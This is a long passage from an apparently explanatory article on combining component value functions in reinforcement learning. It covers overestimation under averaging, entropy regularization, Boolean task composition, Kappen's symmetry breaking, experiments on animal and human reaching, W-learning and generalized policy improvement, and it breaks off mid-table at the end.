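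To apply the correction, the agent has to learn to estimate C for every state, action and weight b, which gets much harder with more than two components. But it does not need to observe both rewards at once, because the formula contains only the two policies. Hunt and colleagues also tried learning C for equal weights only and multiplying it by 4b(1 − b) for other weights, which gives 0.36 times the equal-weight correction at b = 0.1. This shortcut is exact for Gaussian policies of equal width when the correction does not depend on the action. It worked almost as well as the full method on every continuous task except the moving point.

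*Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Adamczyk, Arriojas and colleagues, 2022) extended the correction to any function that combines the rewards, not just a weighted average. The correction is itself the optimal soft Q-function of another task, whose reward measures how far the combined values are from satisfying the Q-learning equation, so an agent can learn it with ordinary soft Q-learning. In a small maze, the correction converged much faster than a value function learned from scratch.

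### Temperature when choosing and temperature when learning

An agent can use a temperature only when choosing actions from values it has already learned, or it can also use one while learning them. The first use never changes the ranking of the actions, because exp(Q/τ) increases with Q. With totals of 1, 1.1 and 1, the vacuum cleaner is most likely to go straight at every temperature. It goes straight 58% of the time at a temperature of 0.1 and 36% at a temperature of 1, and the probability always stays above one third.

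Learning with a temperature changes the values of earlier actions, because they include the soft maximum of the next state's action values. Suppose two components value a pair of actions at (1, 0) and (0, 1). Each component's soft value for the state is τ log(1 + e^{1/τ}). Under the average reward, both actions are worth 0.5, so the correct soft value is 0.5 + τ log 2. Averaging the components' soft values overestimates this by τ/2 times the divergence D_{1/2}.

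For the quadratic steering components, −(a + 1)² and −(a − 1)², the overestimate is instead 1 at every temperature. Their policies are Gaussians centered at −1 and 1 with variance τ/2. For two Gaussians of equal variance, D_{1/2} is the squared distance between the centers divided by four times the variance, so here D_{1/2} is 2/τ. The overestimate is τ/2 times D_{1/2}, so the temperature cancels.

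| Temperature | Divergence, two actions | Overestimate, two actions | Divergence, quadratics | Overestimate, quadratics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | Very large | 0.50 | Very large | 1 |
| 0.1 | 8.6 | 0.43 | 20 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 2 | 1 |

Haarnoja and colleagues point out that deterministic policies have infinite divergence unless they are identical, and conclude that highly random policies should be easier to combine. The table supports this for the two discrete actions but not for the quadratics. A small divergence does not guarantee a small overestimate, because the overestimate also depends on the temperature that produced the divergence. The overestimate can also stay finite as the divergence becomes infinite, and near zero temperature it is only 0.50 for the discrete actions.

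The quadratics' overestimate stays at 1 partly because the headings have no limits, so each component's policy spreads to ever worse headings as the temperature rises. If the agent can steer only between −1 and 1, the overestimate falls from 0.93 at a temperature of 0.1 to 0.47 at 1. With or without these limits, the average is −a² − 1, which peaks at 0. If an obstacle blocks the headings from −0.3 to 0.3 and neither component penalizes hitting it, an agent with unlimited headings steers into it 82% of the time at a temperature of 0.1. At a temperature of 1, this falls to 33%, but only because the agent's choices are more widely scattered.

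The stay-put example of Laroche and colleagues shows both uses of temperature in a task with later steps. With a discount of 0.9, averaging the components' ordinary values gives 0.9 for staying and 0.5 for either goal. The table gives the probability that the agent stays on any one move:

| Temperature | Ordinary values, random choice | Averaged soft values | Best entropy-regularized policy |
|---|---|---|---|
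| Near 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

At a temperature of 1, the averaged soft values lead to almost the same behavior as the best entropy-regularized policy, so the overestimate has little effect under that objective. But the objective favors staying, because every move that keeps the episode going earns another entropy bonus. An agent that learned ordinary values and used the temperature only to choose actions would leave sooner. At temperatures of both 0.1 and 1, the agent using averaged soft values leaves only because it chooses randomly. If it always took the action with the highest averaged value, it would stay forever, because the soft value of staying is 0.94 at the lower temperature and 2.47 at the higher one.

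A different form of entropy regularization can correct the ranking. Adamczyk and colleagues use a penalty for departing from a reference policy π₀ instead of a bonus for randomness. The state value becomes

$$V(s)=\tau\log\sum_a\pi_0(a|s)\,e^{Q(s,a)/\tau}$$

and staying no longer collects bonuses. If the reference policy picks each of the three actions equally often, the averaged value of staying is 0.9 near zero temperature, 0.53 at 1 and 0.48 at 2. Either goal is worth 0.5, so at a temperature of 2 a goal finally ranks first.

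As the temperature rises, V approaches the average of the action values under the reference policy. In this limit, all the components evaluate the same random policy, as in van Seijen and colleagues' method, so their values add exactly but overstate danger.

At low temperatures, the original problem returns. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, a 2026 paper on training with a reference policy, bounds the difference between regularized and ordinary values:

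$$V^*(s)-\tau T\log\frac{1}{p_{\min}}\ \le\ V_\tau(s)\ \le\ V^*(s)$$

With at most ten steps left and a reference policy that gives four available actions equal probability, the regularized value differs from the ordinary optimal value by at most 0.14 at a temperature of 0.01. Components that learn at such a low temperature have nearly the same values as ordinary egocentric components, and averaging them can cause nearly the same errors.

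Learning with a high temperature can rank the wrong action highest even when there is only one value function. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) describes an agent that picks a number between −1 and 1. A negative number leads to a state where numbers between −0.1 and 0.1 earn 1 and all others earn −20. Any other number leads to a state where every choice earns −1. An agent that maximizes reward alone should pick a negative number and then a number close to 0. At a temperature of 1, however, the soft values of the two states are about −0.6 and −0.3, because only a tenth of the choices in the first state earn a positive reward. The soft agent therefore prefers the second state.

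Zhang and colleagues trained an agent on this problem with soft actor-critic, a popular entropy-regularized algorithm, and the agent learned to choose the wrong action. A separate network that estimated the values without entropy ranked the actions correctly. In a simulation of a four-rotor drone with realistic physics, soft actor-critic always failed to learn to follow a path, while a common algorithm that does not maximize entropy succeeded. A narrow safe gap beside an obstacle could cause the same failure, since a precise maneuver tolerates little randomness.

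### Pushing a cylinder and stacking blocks

Haarnoja and colleagues tested averaging with a simulated arm that pushes a cylinder across a table. They trained some components to push the cylinder to a horizontal position of −1, 0 or 1, and another to push it to a vertical position of −1. Averaging a horizontal component with the vertical one should take the cylinder to the point where the two target lines cross.

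They compared three algorithms. Soft Q-learning uses entropy and can represent several peaks. Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) has no entropy bonus and outputs one action. Normalized advantage functions (NAF) also have no entropy bonus, and their Q-functions are quadratic in the action, so they always have a single peak. The table gives the cylinder's average final distance from the target:

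| Target and method | Soft Q-learning | DDPG | NAF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom left, trained directly | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| Bottom left, averaged | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| Bottom middle, trained directly | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.34 |
| Bottom middle, averaged | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Bottom right, trained directly | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Bottom right, averaged | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.43 |

Averaging matched or beat direct training in all but one case, and it needed no new experience. It worked even when one of the components, acting alone, never pushed the cylinder near the crossing point.

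The results do not show that entropy was responsible. Over the three targets, the averaged error was 0.12 for soft Q-learning and 0.13 for DDPG, which has no entropy bonus and to which the bound does not apply. NAF had both the best averaged result and the worst. Haarnoja and colleagues say that its single-peaked policies are poorly suited to combination, but NAF also did badly when they trained it directly on the bottom-middle target, so some of its errors probably have other causes. The task is also easy for averaging because a component that controls the horizontal position does not constrain the vertical one, so the agent can satisfy both components completely.

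The second experiment used a real robot arm. Haarnoja and colleagues trained one policy to press a Lego block onto another, which took two hours and then succeeded in all 20 test runs. They trained another to avoid a fixed obstacle while moving toward the target block, without the extra reward that teaches precise stacking. They then put the obstacle in the way and ran each policy ten times:

| Policy | Stacked the blocks | Behavior |
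|---|---|---|
| Avoidance alone | 0% | Came close to the target block but never attached the other one |
| Stacking alone | 30% | Hit the obstacle every time |
| Combination | 100% | Went around the obstacle and stacked the blocks |

A true success rate of about 70% could still produce ten successes in ten runs, but the improvement over either policy alone is clear. The experiment did not include a combination of policies trained without the entropy bonus, so it does not show how much the bonus helped.

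Adding the value functions suits this task because each policy allows many movements where the other allows few. Many paths lead to the target block, so a detour barely affects stacking until the last few centimeters. The avoidance policy gives movements into the obstacle a very low value and safe movements similar values. Multiplying the policies keeps the movements that are reasonably likely under both. The two goals also overlapped, since the avoidance policy earned reward for approaching the target.

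Urain and colleagues build this pattern into their arm controller by hand. The obstacle component scores all safe accelerations equally, and the target component's variance shrinks as the arm approaches the target. The target component therefore barely penalizes a detour around an obstacle when the arm is far away, and penalizes deviations heavily only near the target, where precision matters.

Averaging fails when both components are strict and their goals are in different places. Hunt and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot to go to either of two separate squares. With averaged soft values, the robot often ended up between the squares, but it performed well with the corrected values. In their grid world with rewards on the left and right, the agent also failed to commit to one side when the values were averaged.

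### Bounds that do not need entropy

Haarnoja and colleagues wrote that without entropy regularization there is no guarantee about how close the averaged values are to the optimal ones. Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2023), in *Bounding the Optimal Value Function in Compositional Reinforcement Learning*, later proved one. For ordinary Q-learning and any positive weights, the optimal value Q* for the combined reward satisfies

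$$\sum_i w_iQ_i(s,a)-\hat C(s,a)\ \le\ Q^*(s,a)\ \le\ \sum_i w_iQ_i(s,a)$$

The allowance Ĉ is the optimal value function of an artificial task with the reward

$$\hat r(s,a)=\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\sum_i w_i\max_{a'}Q_i(s',a')-\max_{a'}\sum_i w_iQ_i(s',a')\right]$$

r̂ is the overestimate that a single egocentric update introduces. Ĉ adds up these errors along the path where they are largest, so it is at most the largest value of r̂ divided by 1 − γ. Adamczyk and colleagues prove a matching result for soft values, which replaces ordinary maxima with soft ones. Haarnoja and colleagues' inequality is a special case of that result.

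In the stay-put example with equal weights, the components' best values average 1 and the best averaged value is 0.9. The error from one more step is therefore 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. If the agent keeps staying, it makes this error at every step, and the discounted total is 0.9. The bound puts the true value of staying between 0 and 0.9. The correct value is 0.45, so the bound holds, but the agent cannot use it to decide whether to stay or take a goal worth 0.5.

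A second result bounds how much reward the agent loses by following the summed values. In this example the bound is 8.1, although no policy can earn more than 0.5. The entropy-regularized and ordinary bounds are both loose because they add up the worst disagreement at every later step.

The bounds can still help an agent that continues learning. Since the weighted sum is never too low, the agent can use it as an upper bound and correct any estimate that exceeds it. Adamczyk and colleagues tried such corrections in a small maze, using a way of combining rewards that gives a lower bound instead, and found that the agent learned more efficiently. *Boosting Soft Q-Learning by Bounding* (2024) derives similar bounds from any estimate of the value function, so the starting values do not have to be exact. One version replaces any update that violates a bound with the bound itself, and another penalizes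 the agent in proportion to the violation.

### The same error in language models

Developers can balance several goals in a language model, such as accuracy and brevity, by training a separate policy for each goal and combining the policies when the model generates text. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) derives such a combination from a regularized objective. The method adds the policies' *logits*, the scores that a model converts into probabilities for the next token (a word or part of a word). Adding logits multiplies the policies' probabilities, as adding soft Q-values does.

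*Metropolis-Hastings Dominates Importance Resampling for Policy Composition* (Kurennoy, Yarullin and Reid, 2026) shows that multiplying policies one token at a time leads to the error that Hunt and colleagues correct. If each policy is optimal for its own reward, with the same temperature and reference policy, then multiplying the probabilities of complete responses gives the optimal policy for the weighted reward. Multiplying next-token probabilities generally does not, because it ignores how much the policies will disagree later.

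In their example, each response is two tokens long. Both policies start with token A with probability 3/8 and token B with probability 5/8. After A, both are equally likely to continue either way. After B, each policy has a different continuation that it chooses with probability 0.9. With equal weights, the geometric means of the two policies' continuation probabilities add up to 1 after A and 2√(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.6 after B. The correct combination therefore gives A a weight of 3/8 × 1 and B a weight of 5/8 × 0.6, which both equal 3/8, so it starts with each token half the time. The token-by-token method starts with B 5/8 of the time, because the policies agree on the first token and the method doesn't account for their conflict over the second.

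The sums that the method uses to rescale its probabilities, such as the 0.6 after B, are lower when the policies disagree more. Kurennoy and colleagues use these sums to correct the result without training anything new. The model generates several complete responses and scores each one by multiplying the sums along it. It starts with the first response and compares it with the others in turn, always switching to a response with a higher score. It switches to a response with a lower score with a probability equal to the new score divided by the current one. In the example, a single comparison reduces the probability of starting with B from 5/8 to 17/32.

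In small problems where Kurennoy and colleagues could calculate every probability, the first comparison removed about 70% to 95% of the average error, measured as divergence from the correct distribution. They also prove that, for any number of responses, the method is at least as accurate as drawing one response at random in proportion to the scores. But neither method can select a response the model didn't generate. When a long response contains many independent conflicts like the one in the example, the number of responses needed for a given accuracy grows exponentially with length.

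## Either-or goals and the value of delaying a choice

Adding values suits an agent that collects a reward for each goal it serves. Getting past an obstacle is an either-or task, because passing on either the left or the right is enough. If one component favors the left and another favors the right, an action is worth roughly the larger of its two values, but the sum also counts the smaller one.

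A soft maximum comes closer to the larger value. Entropy-regularized learning uses it to combine one component's values for several actions. Here it combines several components' values for one action:

$$Q(s,a)=\tau\log\sum_i w_i\,e^{Q_i(s,a)/\tau}$$

The weights w_i are positive and add up to 1. Near zero temperature, the result is the largest of the components' values. At very high temperatures it approaches their weighted average, which ranks actions in the same order as a weighted sum. With equal weights:

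| | Left | Straight | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Component 2 | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Sum | 1 | 1.2 | 1 |
| Soft maximum, temperature 0.1 | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| Soft maximum, temperature 2 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.56 |

The sum is highest for going straight ahead. The soft maximum is highest for the two sides at a temperature of 0.1 and for going straight ahead at 2, with the change at about 1.2. If both components valued going straight ahead at 0.95, it would have the highest soft maximum even at 0.1, but it would then be nearly as good as either side.

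Laroche and colleagues' stay-put example is also an either-or task, because taking one goal ends the episode. The larger of the two components' values for staying is 0.9, which is correct, so an agent that used the maximum would take a goal immediately.

### Why exponentiated values add

For most tasks, no simple formula gives the optimal values of a combined task from those of its components. *Compositionality of optimal control laws* (Todorov, 2009) identifies a class of control problems in which the exponentials of the values add exactly. *Will it Blend?* (van Niekerk, James and colleagues, 2018) proves a matching result for soft Q-functions.

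Their proof uses the form of entropy regularization that penalizes departures from a reference policy π₀. If each action leads to one known next state s′ and there is no discounting, the optimal soft Q-function satisfies

$$Q(s,a)=R(s,a)+\tau\log\sum_{a'}\pi_0(a'|s')\,e^{Q(s',a')/\tau}$$

Dividing by τ and taking exponentials gives

$$e^{Q(s,a)/\tau}=e^{R(s,a)/\tau}\sum_{a'}\pi_0(a'|s')\,e^{Q(s',a')/\tau}$$

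This equation is linear in the exponentiated values, so if e^{Q₁/τ} and e^{Q₂/τ} both satisfy it with the same R, their weighted sum w₁e^{Q₁/τ} + w₂e^{Q₂/τ} does too. The logarithm of this sum, multiplied by τ, is the soft maximum of Q₁ and Q₂.

The components can share R only if their rewards are the same on every step before the end, such as a penalty of 0.1 per move. Their rewards for where the agent finishes may differ. The proof would fail with a discount factor, which would raise the sum on the right to the power γ, making the equation nonlinear.

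The soft maximum also fails when outcomes are random. Suppose a gust of wind is about to carry the agent past the obstacle on a random side. Either side is fine, so waiting for the gust is worth 1. But each component assigns waiting a value of 0.5, because it gives value to only one of the sides, and the soft maximum of 0.5 and 0.5 is 0.5. An agent that uses the soft maximum can therefore undervalue leaving the choice to chance.

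The result also depends on how the combined task is defined. *Leveraging Prior Knowledge in Reinforcement Learning via Double-Sided Bounds* (2023) shows that the rule that combines the values must also combine the final rewards, because a Q-function at the final step is just the reward. At a temperature of 2, the soft maximum combines final rewards of 1 and 0 into 0.56. It therefore exactly solves a task in which either side is worth only 0.56, so the middle, at 0.6, is the better choice. A designer who wants either side to count fully needs a low temperature.

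At low temperatures, however, the weights have little influence. Giving one component nine times the weight of the other has the same effect on the ranking as adding τ log 9 to its values, where τ is the temperature. This amounts to 2.2 at a temperature of 1 but only 0.02 at a temperature of 0.01. van Niekerk and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between being able to adjust the balance of goals and having an agent that acts predictably.

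They tested the method in a small video game where each move gave a reward of -0.1 and collecting the right object gave a reward of 1. They trained one network to collect purple objects and another to collect blue ones. An agent that used the larger of the two networks' values took the shortest path to any purple or blue object, without further training. Training one network directly to keep several options open was difficult, because a high temperature made its behavior extremely random and a low one made it lose some of the options.

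### Combining tasks with "or", "and" and "not"

*A Boolean Task Algebra for Reinforcement Learning* (Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman, 2020) extended this approach to other logical combinations. The final reward for "task 1 or task 2" is the larger of the two tasks' rewards, and for "task 1 and task 2" it is the smaller. For "not task 1", it is the highest possible reward plus the lowest possible reward, minus task 1's reward.

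For the two components in the table above, the minimum value is 0 for left and right and 0.6 for straight. Going straight is therefore correct if the agent has to satisfy both components at once. It would still be correct if its value were only 0.1 in both components, even though adding the values would then rank left and right above it.

Averaging value functions only approximates a goal that joins two conditions with "and". If the agent has to collect a blue square, averaging the rewards also gives it half the reward for a blue circle or a beige square. van Niekerk and colleagues averaged the values of two networks, one that collected blue objects and one that collected squares. The agent usually did well but acted suboptimally near beige squares.

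Taking the minimum of ordinary Q-functions does not work either. Suppose a blue circle and a beige square are close by and the blue square is far away. Both components give high values to staying in the area, each because of an object that does not count. Nangue Tasse and colleagues therefore have each component learn a separate value for every possible goal g, with a large penalty for finishing anywhere else. Each value is then the cost of the path to g plus the reward for finishing there. The path cost c is the same for all the components, so

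$$\min(c+r_1,\ c+r_2)=c+\min(r_1,r_2)$$

and the minimum is exact. The same is true of the maximum. The agent combines the values for each goal separately and then pursues the goal with the highest result.

The researchers trained an agent in a four-room building on two tasks: reaching either of the top rooms and reaching either of the left rooms. It could then solve all 16 logical combinations of these tasks, including "top or left, but not both". In a version with 40 goals, seven training tasks were enough, compared with 40 for a method that could only express "or". However, each task takes longer to learn.

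The proof has the same main restrictions as the one for the soft maximum, including that outcomes can't be random. In further experiments with random outcomes and with rewards that differed along the way, the combined policies were still optimal or very close to it. The gust example therefore shows what can happen, but it may not be typical. When the restrictions aren't met, Adamczyk and colleagues use the plain maximum as a first approximation for an "or" task and then learn a correction.

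### When steering for the middle is best

Heading between two goals can be the best action if chance can partly determine which one the agent reaches. *Path integrals and symmetry breaking for optimal control theory* (Kappen, 2005) describes an agent that moves toward a wall at constant speed. The wall has two very narrow gaps, at sideways positions −1 and 1, and hitting it anywhere else carries an infinite penalty. Random pushes move the agent sideways with a variance of ν per unit of time. Steering sideways at speed u adds a penalty of u²/2 per unit of time.

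Exponentiated values add in this problem even though the outcomes are random. The temperature is no longer a free setting, because it has to equal the noise multiplied by the cost of control, which here is just ν. The value of being at position x with time T left is ν log ψ, where ψ is proportional to the chance that an agent that never steered would drift into one of the gaps. Over time T, random drift has a variance of νT, so

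$$\psi(x)\ \propto\ e^{-(x-1)^2/(2\nu T)}+e^{-(x+1)^2/(2\nu T)}$$

These are two Gaussians of equal height whose centers are 2 apart and whose standard deviation is √(νT). Two such curves merge into one central peak when their centers are at most two standard deviations apart, which here means

$$2\le 2\sqrt{\nu T},\quad\text{or}\quad \nu T\ge 1$$

As long as νT is above 1, the agent therefore does best midway between the gaps, heading straight at the wall. Once νT falls below 1, the value has two peaks, and the agent should move toward one of them. Kappen calls this change *symmetry breaking*, a term from physics for a balanced system that settles on one side.

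The best steering speed is the slope of the value:

$$u=\frac{1}{T}\left[\tanh\left(\frac{x}{\nu T}\right)-x\right]$$

Close to the middle, tanh(x/νT) is about x/νT, so u is about (x/T)(1/νT − 1). This steers the agent back toward the middle when νT is above 1 and away from it when νT is below 1. For an agent halfway between the center and the right-hand gap, with ν = 1:

| Time left | Best steering with noise | Best steering without noise |
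|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.13 | 0.25 |
| 1 | −0.04 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

Negative numbers mean steering toward the middle. Without noise, the agent should head for the nearer gap from the start. Noise often makes early steering wasteful, because a random push may undo it or move the agent to one side without any effort. An agent in the middle that can still choose either gap has twice the ψ of one that has settled on a single gap, so its expected cost is lower by ν log 2, or about 0.69ν. This difference grows with the noise and is zero when there is no noise.

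The same formula can be written as an average of two commands:

$$u=p\,\frac{1-x}{T}+(1-p)\,\frac{-1-x}{T},\qquad p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-2x/(\nu T)}}$$

The two fractions are the speeds that would take the agent directly to the right-hand and left-hand gaps. Averaging these commands is optimal here because the weights depend on the agent's position and the time left, whereas averaging commands with fixed weights can drive a robot into an obstacle. With ν = 1 and the agent at x = 0.1, the right-hand command has a weight of 0.52 when two units of time remain, 0.88 when 0.1 remains and 0.98 when 0.05 remains.

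Todorov derives the general rule, which multiplies each component's weight by its exponentiated value and then rescales the results to sum to 1. When Todorov combined controllers for two distant targets in a simulated arm, the hand went to one or the other depending on where it started, and it could change targets if it was pushed on the way. With targets closer together, or milder penalties for missing them, the same rule makes the controller aim between them.

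Kappen's agent can turn arbitrarily sharply at the last moment, but a car cannot, so it would have to commit to a goal earlier. The mathematics also requires noise and control to act in the same directions. *Linearly Solvable Optimal Control* (Dvijotham and Todorov, 2012) calls this the key restriction. It excludes a robot that random forces can push in a direction it cannot control.

### Flies, locusts and fish

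Animals also head between two attractive places before turning to one of them. In *The geometry of decision-making in individuals and collectives*, Sridhar, Li and colleagues (2021) put 60 fruit flies and 156 desert locusts in virtual reality, where each animal saw two or three identical black pillars in white surroundings. Both species tend to approach such objects.

With two pillars, most of the flies and locusts that reached a pillar started by moving toward the midpoint between the two, then turned toward one at random. They turned when the directions to the pillars were about 110° apart for flies and 90° apart for locusts. Before turning, they faced the midpoint, so they were not simply alternating between the pillars. About 30% of the animals went directly to one pillar.

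The detour is fairly short. If the pillars are 2 meters apart and an animal starts 5 meters from the midpoint, the direct path to either pillar is 5.10 meters. If the animal instead heads for the midpoint and turns toward one pillar when the two are 90° apart in its view, the path is 5.41 meters, or 6% longer. Turning when they are 110° apart makes the path 8% longer than the direct one.

With three pillars, the animals first headed in the average direction of all three, then ruled out one of the outer pillars, and later chose between the remaining two. If they had added together a pull toward each pillar, the pulls to the left and right would have cancelled, and the animals would instead have always reached the middle pillar.

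Sridhar and colleagues explain the turns with a model in which groups of neurons represent the directions to the targets. Groups excite each other when their directions are similar and inhibit each other when their directions are very different. In the simplest version, excitation changes to inhibition when the directions are 90° apart. When the targets are far away, their directions are similar and the network settles on the average direction. As the animal approaches, the angle between the targets grows until one group suppresses the other.

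The researchers also tested young zebrafish, which like to follow other fish. When two virtual fish swam side by side, the real fish followed between them if they were close together, but followed behind just one if they were farther apart. In another test, three virtual fish swam with gaps of 3 and 9 centimeters between them. The real fish spent about as much time between the close pair as near the third fish, which suggests that it treated the pair as a single target.

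The paths resemble those of Kappen's agent, but the two models predict different turning points. If the targets are a distance d to either side of the middle, Kappen's agent commits to a target when νT falls below d², so doubling d makes it turn four times as far from the targets. In the neural model, the turn depends mainly on the angle, so doubling d should roughly double that distance. Changing the distance between the pillars, or adding random sideways motion to the virtual scene, could help show which model fits better.

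It is also unclear what the animals gain by waiting. Sridhar and colleagues found that, just before the turn, their model becomes very sensitive to small differences between the targets, which could help an animal choose the better one. But the pillars were identical, so the experiment could not show whether animals that waited made better choices. The researchers predict that animals taking direct paths decide faster but less accurately.

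### Intermediate reaching movements

People show a similar pattern when they have to start reaching before they know which of two targets is correct. They often move their hand toward a point between the targets, then turn toward the correct one once they know which it is. Chapman et al. (2010) found that the initial direction depends on where the possible targets are and how likely each one is.

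Many researchers took this as evidence that the brain prepares a movement to each target and carries out their average. Others argued that the brain plans one movement, aimed at the middle because that keeps the hand close to both targets. The two explanations often predict the same path, so researchers had to design experiments in which averaging would be a mistake.

In *Hedging Your Bets*, Haith, Huberdeau and Krakauer (2015) trained people to start a reach on the last of four tones. In 30% of trials, the target jumped shortly before the movement. After a 45° jump, people with little time to react often reached between the old and new positions. A typical participant's initial reach direction changed gradually as the time between the jump and the reach increased from 200 to 350 milliseconds. After a 135° jump, where a middle path would be far from both positions, that participant switched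 abruptly at around 350 milliseconds. The switch also became more abrupt after 45° jumps when the researchers put virtual barriers between the targets, although the two correct movements had not changed.

Wong and Haith (2017), in *Motor planning flexibly optimizes performance under uncertainty about task goals*, changed the speed of the reach. Sixteen people saw two possible targets and learned which was correct only after their hands had begun to move. A slow movement leaves time to correct a middle path, but a fast one often does not:

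| Speed early in the reach | Success of intermediate reaches | Success of direct reaches | Share of reaches that were intermediate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20–0.30 m/s | 74.5% | 48.3% | 75.6% |
| 0.40–0.50 m/s | 34.9% | 44.7% | 15.7% |

People mostly used whichever strategy worked better at each speed. In a second experiment with much less time to prepare, they made intermediate reaches in 21% of slow trials and 3% of fast ones. Having less time to prepare did not make these reaches more common, though it should have if averaging were an automatic process that people suppress when they have time. Some participants never made an intermediate reach.

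This shows that people can avoid intermediate movements, but not how the brain produces the ones they make. Alhussein and Smith (2021), in *Motor planning under uncertainty*, point out that fast reaches and widely separated targets encourage people to choose a target before they start moving. They therefore designed two experiments in which people still made intermediate movements, but the two explanations predicted different intermediate movements.

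In the first experiment, 16 people held a robotic handle that pushed their hands sideways as they reached. It pushed one way during reaches to the center and the opposite way during reaches to targets 30° to the left or right. People learned to push back. The researchers then showed the left and right targets together and removed one of them after the hand had moved 3 centimeters. As their hands moved down the middle, people produced the push suited to the center. Averaging the two learned movements would have produced the push suited to the side targets. On a scale from −1 for averaging to +1 for the best single movement, people scored 0.77 before one target disappeared. Allowing for normal variation in the direction of reaches raised the score to 1.0.

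The second experiment reexamined earlier evidence for averaging. The Flanagan Lab's *decision making in action selecting among competing options* describes a test in which an obstacle interfered with reaching for one target but not with reaching straight ahead. People's intermediate reaches shifted away from the obstacle, as averaging would predict, but this shift also made a collision less likely.

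Alhussein and Smith shortened the obstacle so that people reaching for the blocked target went around its outer side. Averaging that path with the path to the other target would bring the hand closer to the obstacle. All 26 participants took the outer path when there was only one target. With two targets, they steered an average of 2.7° away from the obstacle, compared with 0.06° when it was absent. The averaging model had a mean squared error of 163.5 square degrees, compared with 4.2 for the optimization model. With the original, longer obstacle, the results did not clearly favor either model.

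*Grip force when reaching with target uncertainty* (Nashed, Diamond and colleagues, 2017) reached the same conclusion with a different measure. Participants held an object that needed a strong grip on the way to either side but only a light grip along the middle. The evidence favored a single movement planned for the middle over an average of the two side movements, which would have produced a strong grip on the middle path.

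The brain may still prepare more than one movement at a time. In *Action plan co-optimization reveals the parallel encoding of competing reach movements*, Gallivan, Barton and colleagues (2015) told people which target was correct before they moved, but the reach still contained features of the movement toward the other target. The researchers concluded that people had prepared both movements, and found that this let them start sooner. *Action planning and control under uncertainty* (2021) argues that parallel plans compete according to how desirable each one is.

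Muscle recordings give some support to both views. According to *Single-Trial Dynamics of Competing Reach Plans in the Human Motor Periphery*, the first wave of muscle activity was biased toward the target the person did not choose, which sent the hand between the targets. The second wave, which began with the voluntary reach, did not have this bias and compensated for the averaging in the first. Averaging may therefore happen in an early stage of movement that the experiments on deliberate reaches did not measure separately.

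Averaging can also be optimal. In Todorov's and Kappen's problems, the best command is a weighted average of the components' commands, and the weights change as the agent moves. The experiments with forces and obstacles are strong evidence that the brain doesn't average two complete movements planned in advance. They are weaker evidence against the brain keeping a separate control rule for each target and continually reweighting the rules, because each rule could adjust for the hand's current path and any obstacle near it.

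People also differ in how willing they are to delay a choice. *Motor Plans under Uncertainty Reflect a Trade-Off between Maximizing Reward and Success* (2022) links the choice between direct and intermediate reaches to a person's tendency to seek risk and reward. It also reports that the relative values people place on the two targets change with the strategy they use. If so, a model that sets each target's value before computing the best movement would miss part of how people choose.

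## Rules that follow one component or policy at a time

An agent can avoid the overestimate in summed egocentric values by letting one component choose each action, or by scoring every action as if a single known policy will make all the later choices.

### The highest value and the largest loss

Under the simplest rule, the agent takes the action with the highest value in any single component. In the stay-put example of Laroche and colleagues, that action leads to one of the goals, so the agent doesn't get stuck.

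The rule also tends to keep the agent moving toward the same goal. Suppose two goals worth 1 each are two steps away in opposite directions, and the discount is 0.9. Each component's highest value is 0.9 at the start. After one step toward the first goal, its component's highest value rises to 1 and the other's falls to 0.81, so the agent continues toward the first goal.

The flaw is that the rule ignores how much a choice costs the other components:

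| | First action | Second action |
|---|---|---|
| Component 1 | 1 | 0.95 |
| Component 2 | −10 | 0.9 |
| Sum | −9 | 1.85 |

The highest single value is 1, so the agent takes the first action. Component 1 gains 0.05 from this and component 2 loses 10.9.

*W-learning*, a method that Humphrys developed, compares losses instead. It obeys the component that would lose most if the agent ignored it. When every component has a value for every action, the agent can work this out on the spot:

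1. Pick any component as the leader and set its weight to 0.
2. For every other component, subtract its value for the leader's first choice from its value for its own first choice. The difference is its loss.
3. If the largest loss is greater than the leader's weight, make that component the leader, set its weight to that loss, and return to step 2. Otherwise, carry out the leader's first choice.

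In the table, component 1 would lose 0.05 and component 2 would lose 10.9, so the agent follows component 2 and takes the second action.

If the components cannot evaluate each other's actions, each one can learn its loss from experience. Whenever the agent ignores component i in state s, the component updates its weight W_i:

$$W_i(s)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)W_i(s)+\alpha\left[Q_i(s,a_i)-\left(r_i+\gamma\max_{b}Q_i(s',b)\right)\right]$$

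Here α is the learning rate, a_i is the component's first choice, and r_i and s′ are the reward and next state that followed the leader's action. The bracketed term is the value the component expected minus the value it got. The leader doesn't update its weight. If it did, the weight would sink toward its expected loss of 0 until another component took over, and the competition would never settle.

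W-learning considers only the largest single loss. Suppose one component values two actions at 1 and 0, and three others each value them at 0 and 0.9. The agent takes the first action, which is worth 1 in total, although the second is worth 2.7. Humphrys expects sums to have the opposite problem when there are many components. The agent would choose safe actions that suit the majority, and a component about to permanently lose its goal might not outweigh the rest. But if all the values are accurate and in the units of the combined reward, the agent is right to let that component lose.

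Like any method that carries out one component's command unchanged, both rules miss compromise actions, however good they are.

### Generalized policy improvement

*Generalized policy improvement* (GPI) starts from a set of known policies, such as the best policy for each component. For each policy π_i, the agent estimates Q^{π_i}(s,a), the combined reward it would earn by taking action a and then following π_i. It scores each action by its highest value under any of the policies, and takes the action with the highest score:

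$$a^*=\arg\max_a\ \max_i\ Q^{\pi_i}(s,a)$$

The agent can avoid relearning these values for every new set of weights by storing *successor features*, which are the expected discounted totals of each separate reward under each policy. The weighted sum of a policy's successor features is its value for the combined reward.

In the stay-put example, the successor features are:

| | Stay | Take goal 1 | Take goal 2 |
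|---|---|---|---|
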